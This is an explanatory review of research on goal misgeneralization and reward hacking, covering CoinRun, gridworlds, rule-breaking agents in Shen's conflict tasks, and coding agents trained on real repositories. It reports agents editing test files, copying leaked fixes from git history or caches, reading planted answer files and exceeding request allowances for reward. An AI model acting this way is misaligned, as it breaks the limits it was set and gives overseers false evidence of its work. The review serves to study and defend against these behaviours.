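In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) used CoinRun to measure how many levels an agent must train on before it can cope with new ones. The table shows the percentage of levels that the better of their two main networks solved.

| Levels in training | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
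| 100 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 99 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 98 | 98 |

A year later, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to Procgen, a collection of 16 games. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In another experiment, agents played the same levels in the same order every time. They became competent at the first several but did badly once the researchers drew the levels at random.

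These results may not support every kind of variety, because the coin in CoinRun's new levels always stood at the right-hand end, as it had in the old ones. An agent could solve 98% of the new levels by looking for the coin or just by running to the right, and the test could not distinguish the two strategies.

### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether their agent had learned to reach the coin or the end of the level. They trained it on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then put the coin in a random place within its reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

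This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong goal, like the robot that carries mugs to the window. An agent that just gets stuck when conditions change has a different problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add the condition that the agent must be able to reach the intended goal in the new situation. They also point out that skilled pursuit of the wrong goal can do more harm than random behaviour.

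Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of 50,000 new levels. This is weak evidence that the agent was seeking the coin, because a simple program that always moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.5% of levels, as the coin often lay on the way. The agent's extra 3.6 percentage points may have come from avoiding obstacles. In one level, with the coin visible behind it, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely.

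When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test. Randomizing the coin's position in more levels helped further.

### Why the reward could not separate the two goals

Suppose one agent aims for the coin and another aims for the right-hand end. The coin is worth 10 points.

| Level | Reward for running to the end | Reward for seeking the coin |
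|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | 10 | 10 |
| Coin elsewhere, off the route to the end | 0 | 10 |

In the original training levels, only the first row occurs. Both goals earn the same reward there, so training does not favour either. The network tends to learn whichever is easier, which is probably running right, because that does not require recognising a coin. Training on 100,000 levels does not help, because the same coincidence occurs in all of them.

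Moving some coins adds the second row. On Armstrong and colleagues' figures, an agent that runs to the end misses about 41% of the moved coins. If the coin has moved in 2% of levels, the agent misses 0.8% of all coins (0.02 × 0.41). Such a small loss can still change what the agent learns, because seeking the coin loses no reward in the other 98% of levels. A developer could also easily overlook the loss, since an agent with the wrong goal would collect about 99% as many coins in training as one with the right goal.

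Levels without a reward can also provide the information that separates the goals. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 such levels, with the coins moved, and work out two candidate goals. A person then chose between them by looking at a picture of each. After more training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of new levels. This evidence is weaker than the rest because Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their own company's proprietary method.

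### Variation in the feature that misleads

Varying the levels helps an agent more when it makes the cue less reliable. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. The agent still went to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. Heading for the corner still works well if the cheese is always near it.

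A richer setting can introduce a misleading cue. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a three-dimensional world that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. The reward was correct throughout training, but the agent trained alongside a partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, although its observations showed that it was losing points.

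Another of their examples involves a language model, Gopher, and no reinforcement learning. The researchers showed it ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions, each with two unknown values that it had to ask the user for. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" Much like the pupils who combined the sheep and the goats, Gopher followed the routine that every earlier problem had called for.

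In a third example, more varied experience fixed the problem. Agents had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them, and in longer tests they kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Agents trained in 100-step episodes also met situations without monsters, and they switched to apples when the monsters were gone.

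### Unrealistic pictures and real objects

Engineers who train robots in simulation have a similar problem, because anything peculiar to the simulator can become a misleading cue. One solution is to make the simulator more realistic. Another is to vary its appearance at random, as Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) did in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They generated hundreds of thousands of crude images of geometric objects on a table, giving the surfaces random colours, gradients or chequered patterns. They also varied the lighting, the camera position and the number of other objects. A network that had to locate a particular object therefore had to rely on its size and shape rather than its colour.

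The researchers then tested the networks on 480 webcam images of real objects. The average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images, but the networks were still accurate enough for a robot to pick up objects from a cluttered table. Most of the networks had first trained on ordinary photographs, but networks without that training were usually just as accurate. The networks learned from labelled images, not rewards, so the study supports the general point about cues more than any claim about agents.

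Realism may still have some value. *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) reports that high-quality textures worked much better than computer-generated patterns for locating a cube in real images. However, the high-quality textures were also more varied, so either realism or variety could explain the difference. In the same study, a model trained only on varied simulated images did better than one trained on real images, which were too few to cover the range of conditions.

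Variation helps when it breaks the link between the cue and the goal. Added realism does not help if it leaves that link intact. For example, lifelike graphics in CoinRun would still have left the coin at the end of every level. This fits the finding from medical training that functional fidelity matters more than physical fidelity.

### Terminal agents in changed environments

Language-model agents also come to rely on regularities in their environments. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied agents that type commands into a computer terminal. They took a successful attempt at a task, found a condition it depended on, and changed that condition without telling the agent. In one task, an agent has to count the errors and warnings in log files. The researchers stored the same text in a different encoding, so the usual search command found nothing.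 One agent inspected the files, decoded them and counted correctly, while another repeated the search and reported zeros.

The instructions and the grader stayed the same, and the researchers checked that each changed task was still solvable. Across seven models, the average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on one set of tasks, from 63.6% to 37.6% on a second, and from 56.2% to 39.8% on a third. Telling the agents what had changed recovered about 72% of the loss on the first set. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out what was different.

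Ordinary training made agents better at the tasks but left them almost as dependent on familiar conditions as before. The next table shows success rates for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on tasks from the first set that it had not trained on.

| Training | Original tasks (%) | Changed tasks (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on these tasks | 36.3 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
| 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9 | 11.1 | 45.8 |
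| 4,000 ordinary tasks and 4,000 changed versions of them | 59.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 |

With the same number of training tasks, including changed versions nearly tripled success on changed tasks without reducing success on the original ones. The gap in success between original and changed tasks was no smaller than before training, but the model did far better on both. A larger model showed the same pattern.

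Singh and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 rate the realism of the changes from 1 to 5. It gave 72% of them a 4 or 5 for how plausibly they could occur in practice, and 87% a 4 or 5 for how faithfully the environment reproduced them. So agents struggled in fairly realistic conditions, although GPT-5.5 had also devised the changes and its ratings may be too high. The researchers used the ratings to balance their test sets. The success rates combine realistic and contrived changes, so they do not show whether realism makes adaptation easier or harder.

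While building the test, the researchers discarded any changed task on which they saw the agent cheat. The study therefore measures how well agents adapt when a familiar method stops working, not reward hacking.

### Scoring flaws in very plain settings

Agents can find scoring flaws without a rich environment. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. The agent sees a grid of symbols and a list of possible moves. In several environments, the score the agent receives differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted.

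In Boat Race, for example, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track. It earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can collect points without finishing a lap by stepping on and off the same tile. GPT-5-mini did this repeatedly without any training on the task. In another environment, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can use a bucket to make them all appear watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 points on the visible score in this environment and 3.4 on the hidden one.

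The prompts did not state the goal, so some of these failures may have been misunderstandings. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22. A related model that reasons at greater length scored 48 without the instruction, so they concluded that the missing goal was not the main problem. But stating the goal closed more than half of the gap between the two models, so its absence clearly mattered.

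Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to maximise the visible score. Before training, these models did badly on both scores. In Boat Race, training raised the visible score of the two largest to about 22, but their hidden score ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps. The models found the loop so quickly that they never tried a full lap, so the algorithm had no better attempt to reward.

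Several remedies failed in the environments where Çağatan and Zhao tried them, including giving credit for individual steps, showing the model more of its past moves and encouraging more random behaviour. A prompt that told the model to explore delayed the exploit but did not prevent it. The researchers did not test richer versions of the same tasks, so their results cannot show whether more context would have made the exploits rarer.

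Models of every size learned the intended task in an environment where the obstacles move between training and testing and the visible score matches what the designers want. Moving the arrow tiles in Boat Race would not have helped in the same way, because an agent can step on and off a tile wherever the tile is placed.

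## Agents trained with the rules stated but not scored

Some of the cheating in Çağatan and Zhao's gridworlds may have been misunderstanding. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained agents on tasks that are much harder to misunderstand. The tasks resemble office work, and the instructions state the rules, such as how many requests the agent may send to an outside service. But the reward depends only on the work, and an agent can earn more by breaking a rule than by following all of them.

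Stating the rules should prevent most shortcuts if agents take shortcuts because nobody has told them what is acceptable, but training should still produce violations if the reason is that shortcuts earn more reward.

### Tasks in which breaking a rule pays

In one of Shen's tasks, the agent must finish a list of jobs before a deadline. It can do the computing locally or send requests to an external service through an API. The instructions set an allowance for these requests, but nothing stops the agent from exceeding it, and the extra requests still help complete the jobs. The allowance covers all accounts together, so the agent can't get around it by switching accounts. The environment records every request, even if a billing credit reduces the invoice.

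The reward in the API task measures the work accurately, and an agent that exceeds its allowance accomplishes more. The flaw is that the scoring doesn't account for whether the agent had permission. In another task, Validation, the agent repairs software and publishes a report on whether the software passes its checks. The reward is based on the report, so the agent can score well without repairing much by publishing an old report that no longer applies.

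Shen calls this situation a reward–context conflict and defines it by two conditions. First, the agent must be able to reach the basic goal of the task without breaking any rule. Otherwise, a violation might only show that the task was impossible. Second, the best attempt that breaks a rule must earn more than the best attempt that keeps them all:

best compliant value < best violating value

Shen checks both conditions by running sequences of actions through the tools the agent will use. One sequence keeps the rules and reaches the goal, which establishes the first condition. For the second, Shen needs to know the most that any compliant attempt could earn. Shen calculates this exactly where possible and otherwise solves an easier version of the task, for example one that ignores the limits on individual accounts and the order in which jobs have to be done. Removing restrictions cannot lower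 the best possible score, so the result is a ceiling on what a compliant attempt can earn. Shen then runs a sequence that breaks a rule, and keeps the task only if that sequence earns more than the ceiling.

In one billing task, the best attempt that follows the rules scores 0.87, while one that makes unauthorised requests and submits out-of-date evidence scores 0.91. Both attempts do all the required work.

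Shen also uses the ceiling to count cheating strictly. A violation counts as profitable only if the attempt earned more than any compliant attempt could have. An agent that exceeds its allowance by mistake and gains little has still broken a rule, but its violation is not counted as profitable.

### What the agents learned from task reward

Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters. In the main API comparison, each version made 48 attempts at 24 tasks that limited the number of requests. The share of attempts containing a profitable violation rose from 12.5% before training to 70.8% after training with task reward alone. The average share of available work completed rose from 67.5% to 90.8%.

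The model also became better at the job. On versions of the same tasks with an allowance large enough to permit heavy use of the service, its average work score rose from 0.834 to 0.999. A developer who tested it only on these versions would see a large improvement and no violations.

In Validation, the agent learned during training to produce good reports instead of good software. Attempts with a rule violation that increased its reward rose from one in 48 to all 48, and the amount of actual repair fell from 0.926 to 0.208 even in the version of the task with looser rules.

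These results also show that a well-behaved starting model gives little protection. Context that makes violations rare at the outset might keep them from being rewarded, because training can reinforce only what the agent tries. But in Validation, a starting rate of one violation in 48 was evidently not low enough to prevent this. In another API test, Shen selected nine tasks on which the untrained model had broken no rules in four attempts at each. After training, the model broke a rule and benefited from it in 32 of 36 attempts at these tasks.

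### When only some tasks reward violations

Most training tasks probably do not reward rule-breaking, so Shen also mixed conflict tasks with ordinary ones in which the agent had permission to use the resources it needed. When 25% of tasks contained a conflict, 18.8% of restricted API attempts contained a profitable violation, compared with 81.3% after the same amount of training when all tasks contained one. However, the agent trained on the 25% mixture later reached 97.9%, after 128 training updates.

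The ordinary tasks seem to have delayed the shortcut without preventing it. At the matched comparison, each agent had trained on 64 cases, which included roughly 16 conflicts for the agent with the 25% mixture and 64 for the other. By the end of its longer run, the agent with the 25% mixture had trained on 256 tasks, about 64 of them with conflicts. The number of conflicts an agent has encountered may therefore matter more than their share of the training data. Results were less consistent on a second task, allocating a budget over several periods. The rate of profitable violations ended at 83.3% with the 25% mixture, 50.0% with about half conflicts and 68.8% with all conflicts, but the three runs differed in length.

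A minority of tasks can have this much influence for the same reason a few moved coins did in CoinRun. In Shen's ordinary tasks, an agent that ignores the allowance can earn the same reward as one that respects it, because the allowance permits all the useful requests. Only the conflict tasks distinguish between the two, because ignoring the allowance earns more reward there.

### How large a penalty has to be

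Shen's remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty, λ, from the reward of any attempt that breaks a rule at any point. Suppose that V_c is the most a compliant attempt can earn and V_s is the most a violating attempt can earn before the penalty. Keeping the rules is the better strategy when

V_c > V_s − λ

which rearranges to

λ > V_s − V_c

For example, if the best violation earns 0.95 and the best compliant attempt earns 0.70, the penalty has to be more than 0.25 for the compliant attempt to score higher. A penalty of 0.20 would leave the violation ahead at 0.75, while a penalty of 0.30 would reduce it to 0.65.

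Shen used a penalty of 1. If rewards run from 0 to 1, this makes any violation score lower than the best compliant attempt, unless that attempt scores 0 and the violation scores 1 before the penalty, in which case they tie. A smaller penalty is riskier because the certified examples give only a minimum for how much the best violation outscores the best compliant attempt. In the billing task, the violation that Shen ran beat the best compliant attempt by 0.04, but another violation might beat it by more.

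The formula also assumes that the grader catches every violation. If it caught only half of them, the average penalty would be λ/2, and λ in the example above would have to exceed 0.50. Shen's environments record every relevant action, which few real workplaces do. A fixed penalty also gives an agent that has already broken one rule no reason to follow the others.

The next table compares the untrained model with versions trained on the two kinds of reward. Safe completion means finishing the task without breaking a rule at any stage.

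| API tasks | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion, restricted allowance | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Any violation, restricted allowance | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Profitable violation, restricted allowance | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Average work, restricted allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Average work, larger allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

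The penalty did more than make the agent cautious, because the agent sent more requests when it was allowed to. In one pair of tasks, it sent 9 requests under the smaller allowance and 17 under the larger one, and its work score rose from 0.708 to 1.000 without a violation. The tasks differed only in the allowance, so the agent must have read it. Reading the allowance brings no benefit under task reward alone, but the penalty makes it useful to the agent.

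The agent had not just memorised one phrase. Shen tested three restricted allowances, each in two wordings, with 288 attempts per model in total. The untrained model broke the rules profitably 10 times, the model trained on task reward 135 times and the model trained with the penalty once. When Shen replaced the shared allowance with a separate one for each account, a rule that was not used in training, the counts were 15, 75 and 3 out of 96.

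The penalty worked less well when it was added after an agent had learned the shortcut. Shen took a model already trained on task reward and continued training it with and without the penalty. The agent still broke a rule in 34 of 48 API attempts with the penalty, compared with 44 of 48 without it.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, found much the same when they trained agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks. Agents rewarded only for the outcome solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every attempt, for example by repeating a request just after it was refused. Adding a penalty for each violation brought the violation rate close to zero while success stayed high. They repeated the training from five random starting points, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of one run.

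Li and Shi also explain why rewarding only the outcome gives so little guidance. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same task. If they all succeed, they all earn the same reward, so r − b in the update formula is zero and the agent learns nothing from them. A penalty for breaking the rules gives the attempts that broke them a lower reward than those that kept them.

But penalising violations without rewarding the outcome fails in another way, because the safest way to avoid violations is to do nothing. When Li and Shi tested this, success fell to zero in every run. To get reliable results, they also needed extra help, including credit for required steps and a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour. Shen's agents didn't need demonstrations, perhaps because the untrained model already followed the rules most of the time.

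### Rules that change during the work

Shen then tested the agents on tasks where the rules change partway through. In one, the agent has to release work with a current test report and approval. After the work has passed its tests, the owner changes the testing rule and withdraws the approval. The work is still correct, but its test report and approval are no longer current. In a typical case, the agent trained on task reward released the work with the old approval, while the agent trained with the penalty reran the test and obtained a new approval first.

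On 32 new tasks of a kind neither agent had trained on, safe completion was 53.1% after training on task reward and 89.1% after training with the penalty. It was 67.2% for the untrained model, so part of the 36-point difference comes from task reward lowering safe completion. All three versions completed all the work.

The agent trained on task reward broke a rule in 30 of 64 attempts, but only six of those violations were profitable by Shen's strict definition. In the others, the agent may just have failed to keep up with the changes rather than tried to gain reward.

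Harder tasks combined changing paperwork with permission to use an outside supplier, which the owner withdrew and later partly restored. The safe completion rate was 45.3% after training with the task reward and 56.3% after training with the penalty. The agent trained with the penalty still broke a rule in nearly half of its attempts.

Shen also set the changing-paperwork tasks in four workplaces, with different names and descriptions but the same calculations and rules. The table gives the percentage of 48 attempts that each version completed safely.

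| Setting | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 77 | 52 | 88 |
| Financial settlement | 56 | 33 | 83 |
| Manufacturing quality | 58 | 35 | 83 |
| Public services | 27 | 33 | 46 |

The setting had a large effect. Before any training, the model completed 77% of tasks safely in the warehouse but only 27% in public services, although the job and the rules were the same. The comparison does not show which details caused the difference, and none of the four settings is clearly richer than the others. Still, a developer who tested an agent only in the warehouse would greatly overestimate how well it follows rules.

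### How far the results extend

Shen used one small model, and a stronger one might start with fewer violations or find subtler ones. Each comparison also uses only one trained model of each kind. The test attempts give some idea of how much results vary between tasks, but another training run could have turned out differently.

The tasks are also artificial, since Shen built them so that agents would gain by breaking a rule. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* therefore shows what happens when agents have such an incentive but gives little evidence of how common these incentives are. Two of the agents' submissions to BAITBENCH, an outside set of machine-learning tasks, used forbidden test data, but Shen did not estimate how often this happened.

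*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) offers some evidence from tasks that nobody designed to reward breaking a rule. In AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks in areas such as banking, 71 of 570 successful training attempts (12%) broke a rule. In a set of airline customer-service tasks, only 1 of 152 successful attempts did so in one batch and 10 of 189 in another. The airline grader indirectly enforces many of the rules, because it compares the final database with the correct one, and a forbidden change to a booking often makes the attempt fail. It still misses some violations, since a different model broke rules in 17 of 98 successful airline attempts.

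Shen did not test instructions that left out the rules or explained at greater length why they mattered. The results show that stating the rules is not enough to prevent violations when violations are rewarded, but they do not show whether it reduces them.

### Has anyone compared thin and rich context in training?

The most direct test would be to train one group of agents on bare versions of a set of tasks and another on detailed versions, with the same grader and available shortcut, and count how often each group cheats. No published experiment appears to have done this. Several come close, but each lacks an essential part of this design.

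The study closest in method is *Consistency Is Not Validity*, in which De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to argue about moral dilemmas. They trained one version on dilemmas from classic novels and another on dilemmas generated without a literary source. The reward for both came from the model's own comparisons of its arguments. Both versions learned the same confident style, with many more uses of "must" and "should". Of the style changes in the version trained on the novels, 69% also appeared in the other version, at nearly the same strength. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that the style came mainly from the reward.

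Training on the novels had one possible advantage. When responding to requests for advice, the version trained on generated dilemmas sided with the person telling the story 4.6 percentage points more often than the version trained on the novels. But a third version, trained on the novels with a different change to the method, also did this more often, by 3.7 points, so the source of the dilemmas may not explain the difference. Each version was trained only once, and none of them was an agent with a task to cheat on.

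Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Abstract to Contextual*, varied the context more cleanly. They had a model rewrite about 50,000 mathematics problems as realistic scenarios with the same answers, then trained models on the original problems, the scenarios or a mixture. The table shows the percentage of problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition that the largest model (14 billion parameters) solved.

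| Training material | Original problems | Same problems in a scenario | Scenario with some conditions left implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare problems | 50.4 | 39.0 | 25.2 |
| Scenarios | 58.3 | 46.4 | 38.8 |
| Both | 56.5 | 52.5 | 38.8 |

Training on scenarios improved the models' performance on both scenarios and bare problems, a better result than Webb and Yasui's pupils achieved after four weeks of projects. But DeepSeek R1 wrote the worked solutions for the bare problems, while Qwen3-32B wrote those for the scenarios. The trained models also belonged to the Qwen3 family, so they may have found Qwen3-32B's solutions easier to learn from. They learned by imitating solutions, not by pursuing a reward, so they had no grader to exploit.

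A third study, *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026), has suitable tasks but did not train on both kinds. It developed the method that Shen later used to build the conflict tasks. The study presented the same planning problems in three forms, scored on the same scale. An untrained model averaged 0.962 when it could read the whole problem and write an answer, 0.231 when it had the same information but had to act step by step, and 0.204 when it also had to find the information itself. Training on the interactive form raised the three scores to 0.992, 0.875 and 0.815.

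Turning a written problem into a working environment changes what an agent has to learn, even when the mathematics stays the same. For example, the untrained model would spend nearly all of a shared budget in the first few periods because it planned one period at a time. But the study had no group trained only on the written problems, and it measured how good the plans were, not whether the agents cheated.

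Other researchers have deliberately studied cheating in plain environments. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models two short files, one with a number puzzle and one with the test for its solution. A model could solve the puzzle or rewrite the test so that it always passed. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Several of the others learned to cheat during reinforcement learning if they were first trained on about 15,600 worked solutions, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. One ended up cheating in 96% of its attempts.

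The habit carried over to ordinary programming exercises, so agents can learn a shortcut in a bare environment and use it in other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues chose a small environment partly because it is hard to trace the cause of cheating in a large one. Anyone comparing bare and detailed tasks would face the same difficulty, since added files and tools can create new shortcuts as well as provide context.

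Shen's method could avoid much of this, because it separates the rules of a task from its description. A researcher could keep the API task's jobs, allowance and reward, and write three sets of instructions for it. The first would state only the allowance. The second would also explain that other teams depend on the same service, and the third would add messages from those teams and describe what happened the last time someone used up the quota. The extra material might make violations rarer at first. Whether they stayed rare would depend on whether the agent still tried the shortcut often enough for the reward to reinforce it. In Validation, a starting rate of one attempt in 48 was enough for that.

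## Coding agents trained in real repositories and on real users

Shen built tasks in which breaking a rule would earn more reward. Developers who train coding agents on real software projects try to avoid such tasks, but the projects often contain unplanned shortcuts. Real projects are also the richest context in common use for training. One project can contain thousands of files, years of recorded changes, build tools and the programmers' own tests.

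### How a past bug becomes a training task

Programmers keep a project in a repository, where a version-control system (usually Git) records each set of changes as a commit. Someone who finds a bug describes it in an issue, and someone who fixes it submits the new code in a pull request. *MiMo-V2.6*, a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes how the company turns these records into tasks for agents. If the issue describes the change fully enough, it becomes the agent's instructions. Otherwise, a language model writes a similar description from the fix, leaving out details that would reveal the solution. The agent receives the code as it stood before the fix, called the base commit.

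The agent has to pass hidden tests that the old code fails. According to Epoch AI, a research group, it also has to pass a second set of tests that the old code already passed, so it cannot earn the reward by repairing one feature and breaking another. Xiaomi's developers ran the tests with and without the original fix and required the same results in eight reruns to weed out tests that pass or fail at random.

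Stable tests can still measure the wrong thing. Xiaomi therefore had a coding agent attempt each task four times and had another agent compare the attempts with the instructions. If a wrong repair passed, the tests probably left out a requirement. If a correct repair failed, they probably required something that wasn't in the instructions. Messick would have called the first flaw construct underrepresentation and the second construct-irrelevant variance.

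The way developers prepare an environment can leave the answer in it. Gui explains that they usually copy the whole repository and then reset it to the base commit. Resetting changes the files that the agent sees first, but later commits, including the fix, stay in the copy's history unless someone deletes them.

### How often agents find the answer

Some of Xiaomi's agents found published fixes by installing a newer release of the program and reading its code. Others downloaded the corrected file or looked up the programmers' discussion of the bug. Their repairs could pass every test even though the agents had not worked them out from the bug report.

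Training can lead a coding agent to look into a repository's later history on almost every attempt. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model trained on repositories with that history intact. The model looked into it in about 5% of attempts at step 10 of training and in 99% by step 200. Looking added about 0.30 to average reward, so the update rule kept making it more likely.

*MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes similar leaks in a training mixture of coding, terminal and office tasks. In one part of the mixture, CodeWorld, an agent has to add a feature described in a requirements document. During one early run, agents exploited existing copies of the finished code in 12.33% of all attempts and 42.84% of the attempts that earned reward.

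Those percentages imply that attempts that used leaked code were about five times as likely to earn reward as those that didn't, whatever the overall success rate was. For example, if 200 of 1,000 attempts earned reward, about 123 attempts would have used leaked code, and 86 of these would have earned reward, a success rate of 70%. Of the other 877 attempts, 114 would have earned reward, or 13%.

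A repository can still contain the answer after its history is deleted. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, created training tasks by removing a feature from a working project and asking its model to write it again. The project's tests supplied the reward. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model found a leftover cache from a tool that checks Python code, worked out its format and recovered the description of a deleted function. In another case, the model reconstructed a missing programming interface from compiled Java code. Cursor discovered these workarounds with monitoring software that uses agents. It had used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for its previous model.

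Reconstructing a function from a cache takes considerable skill, and a programmer who had lost the source code might do the same. But the reward here reinforces the wrong skill, because the task was meant to train the model to write the feature.

### Cleaning environments and searching for more leaks

Developers have responded mainly by removing the leaked material. Xiaomi's team deleted every commit after the base commit, along with build logs, leftover patches and caches that might reveal the solution. They also cut off the network so agents could not download the fix. Zhang and colleagues removed history that revealed the solution, build products, and installed copies of the target project.

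Tests also need protection. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that agents edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases before its developers began withholding the tests until grading and undoing any changes to them. Zhang and colleagues likewise isolate the protected test files and restore them before scoring.

Xiaomi's developers then had another agent try to break the cleaned environments. They gave it examples of known leaks, and it found many others that neither the cleanup nor earlier training had revealed. After each round of repairs, they reran the agent, which kept finding more until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

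During training, a grading agent also reviewed attempts and gave zero reward to those it confirmed had relied on a leaked answer. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% throughout the final run, which is encouraging, but this figure excludes any exploits the grader missed. Xiaomi also combined several defences, including earlier training on corrected examples of cheating, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

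An outside audit suggests that leaks are hard to eliminate. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that the finished code was still on the main branch in 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks, about a fifth. Xiaomi may have used different copies of these tasks in its final run. Still, a search for leaks that stops when one agent finds no more can miss leaks that a better searcher would find.

The grading agent also found problems unrelated to leaks. When Xiaomi trained a model on test results without the grading agent, the model increasingly wrote code that hid errors, relaxed input checks or added workarounds in case the tests needed them. When the grading agent compared several attempts at the same task, the model tended to make smaller changes that stayed within the request. Because the codebase was real, the grader could judge more than test results, such as whether a repair fitted the surrounding code.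 Wiggins hoped for this benefit of context when he asked for reasons as well as answers. Grading took 12.7% of the computation for the larger of Xiaomi's two models.

### Longer workflows and harder work

Leaks matter less if agents seldom use them, and how often they do depends partly on the task. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on processing data, searching server logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing data from many files. The tasks come in an independent version, where the agent does one step as a separate task, and a chained version, where it does several steps in order and has to use the files it produced earlier.

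In one task, the agent has to search logs for the identification numbers of certain requests. Doing this properly takes about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers that the grading system had left nearby and copied them in two commands. The answers were correct, so only the record of the agent's actions revealed the shortcut.

Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, somewhat more common in chains of three or four, and much more common in chains of five. Thaman attributes the jump at five to hidden scoring. Agents can check their own work in the first four steps, but the grader scores the fifth on hidden data. Because the fifth step always has hidden scoring, the benchmark cannot separate the effect of hidden scoring from that of a longer chain. The result still casts some doubt on the idea that hiding the grader makes honest work the safest course, since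 an agent that cannot tell whether its work is good enough may be more inclined to fake it.

Thaman also chained together much simpler tasks, such as checking dates and email addresses. At five steps, the average exploit rate was 2.3% for these and 8.1% for the realistic workflows. The realistic workflows offered more opportunities for shortcuts and were also harder. Making the tasks harder without changing the available exploits raised the exploit rate in all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Successful honest attempts took a median of 23 commands on the harder versions and 12 on the standard ones. Realistic tasks are often long, so a shortcut saves more effort.

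Training history also seems to matter. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two models share the same design and initial training, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mostly on worked examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. This later training could also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only observational. An overall gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The breakdown by type of work is less reliable because it includes rates below 1%, which would require more trials per type than Thaman describes.

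### What hardening achieved

Thaman then tried four defences, separately and together. The next table shows the share of cases with an exploit, averaged over all the models.

| Defence | What it does | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves grading scripts and related files near the agent's work, as many benchmarks do | 6.5% |
| Randomized outputs | Changes file names or adds a code that has to reappear in later files | 5.2% |
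| Step checks | Verifies intermediate results as well as the final one | 4.4% |
| Restricted files | Shows the agent only the files it needs | 4.1% |
| Protected grading | Runs the grader out of the agent's reach and rejects malformed answers | 3.8% |
| All four | | 0.8% |

Together, the defences cut exploits by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%. The agents completed 82.8% of tasks correctly with the defences and 83.2% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Agents that had been taking shortcuts could evidently do most of the work without them.

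Part of the reduction follows from the method, since an agent cannot copy answers from a file that has been removed. Thaman also tested models that had already finished training. A model that trains in a hardened environment has many thousands of attempts to find any remaining weakness, and *Arctic-SWE* found that a habit starting in 5% of attempts can spread to nearly all of them.

### Do open-ended settings breed reward hacking?

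*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) argues that two features of real work encourage reward hacking. Instructions are ambiguous, because nobody can list everything an agent may or may not do. The environment is also open-ended, with many tools and files, some of which an agent can use to bypass the task.

The researchers measured this behaviour by placing simple text games inside a simulated file system. In Wordle, for example, the agent has to guess a hidden word from clues about its letters. The prompt gives the rules but does not say whether the agent may read other files, one of which contains the answer. The researchers planted each exploit themselves, so software could record every use of it. Each run consisted of three games. Across 12 models, agents read a planted solution in 12.7% of runs and exploited a planted bug in the game's code in 34.8%.

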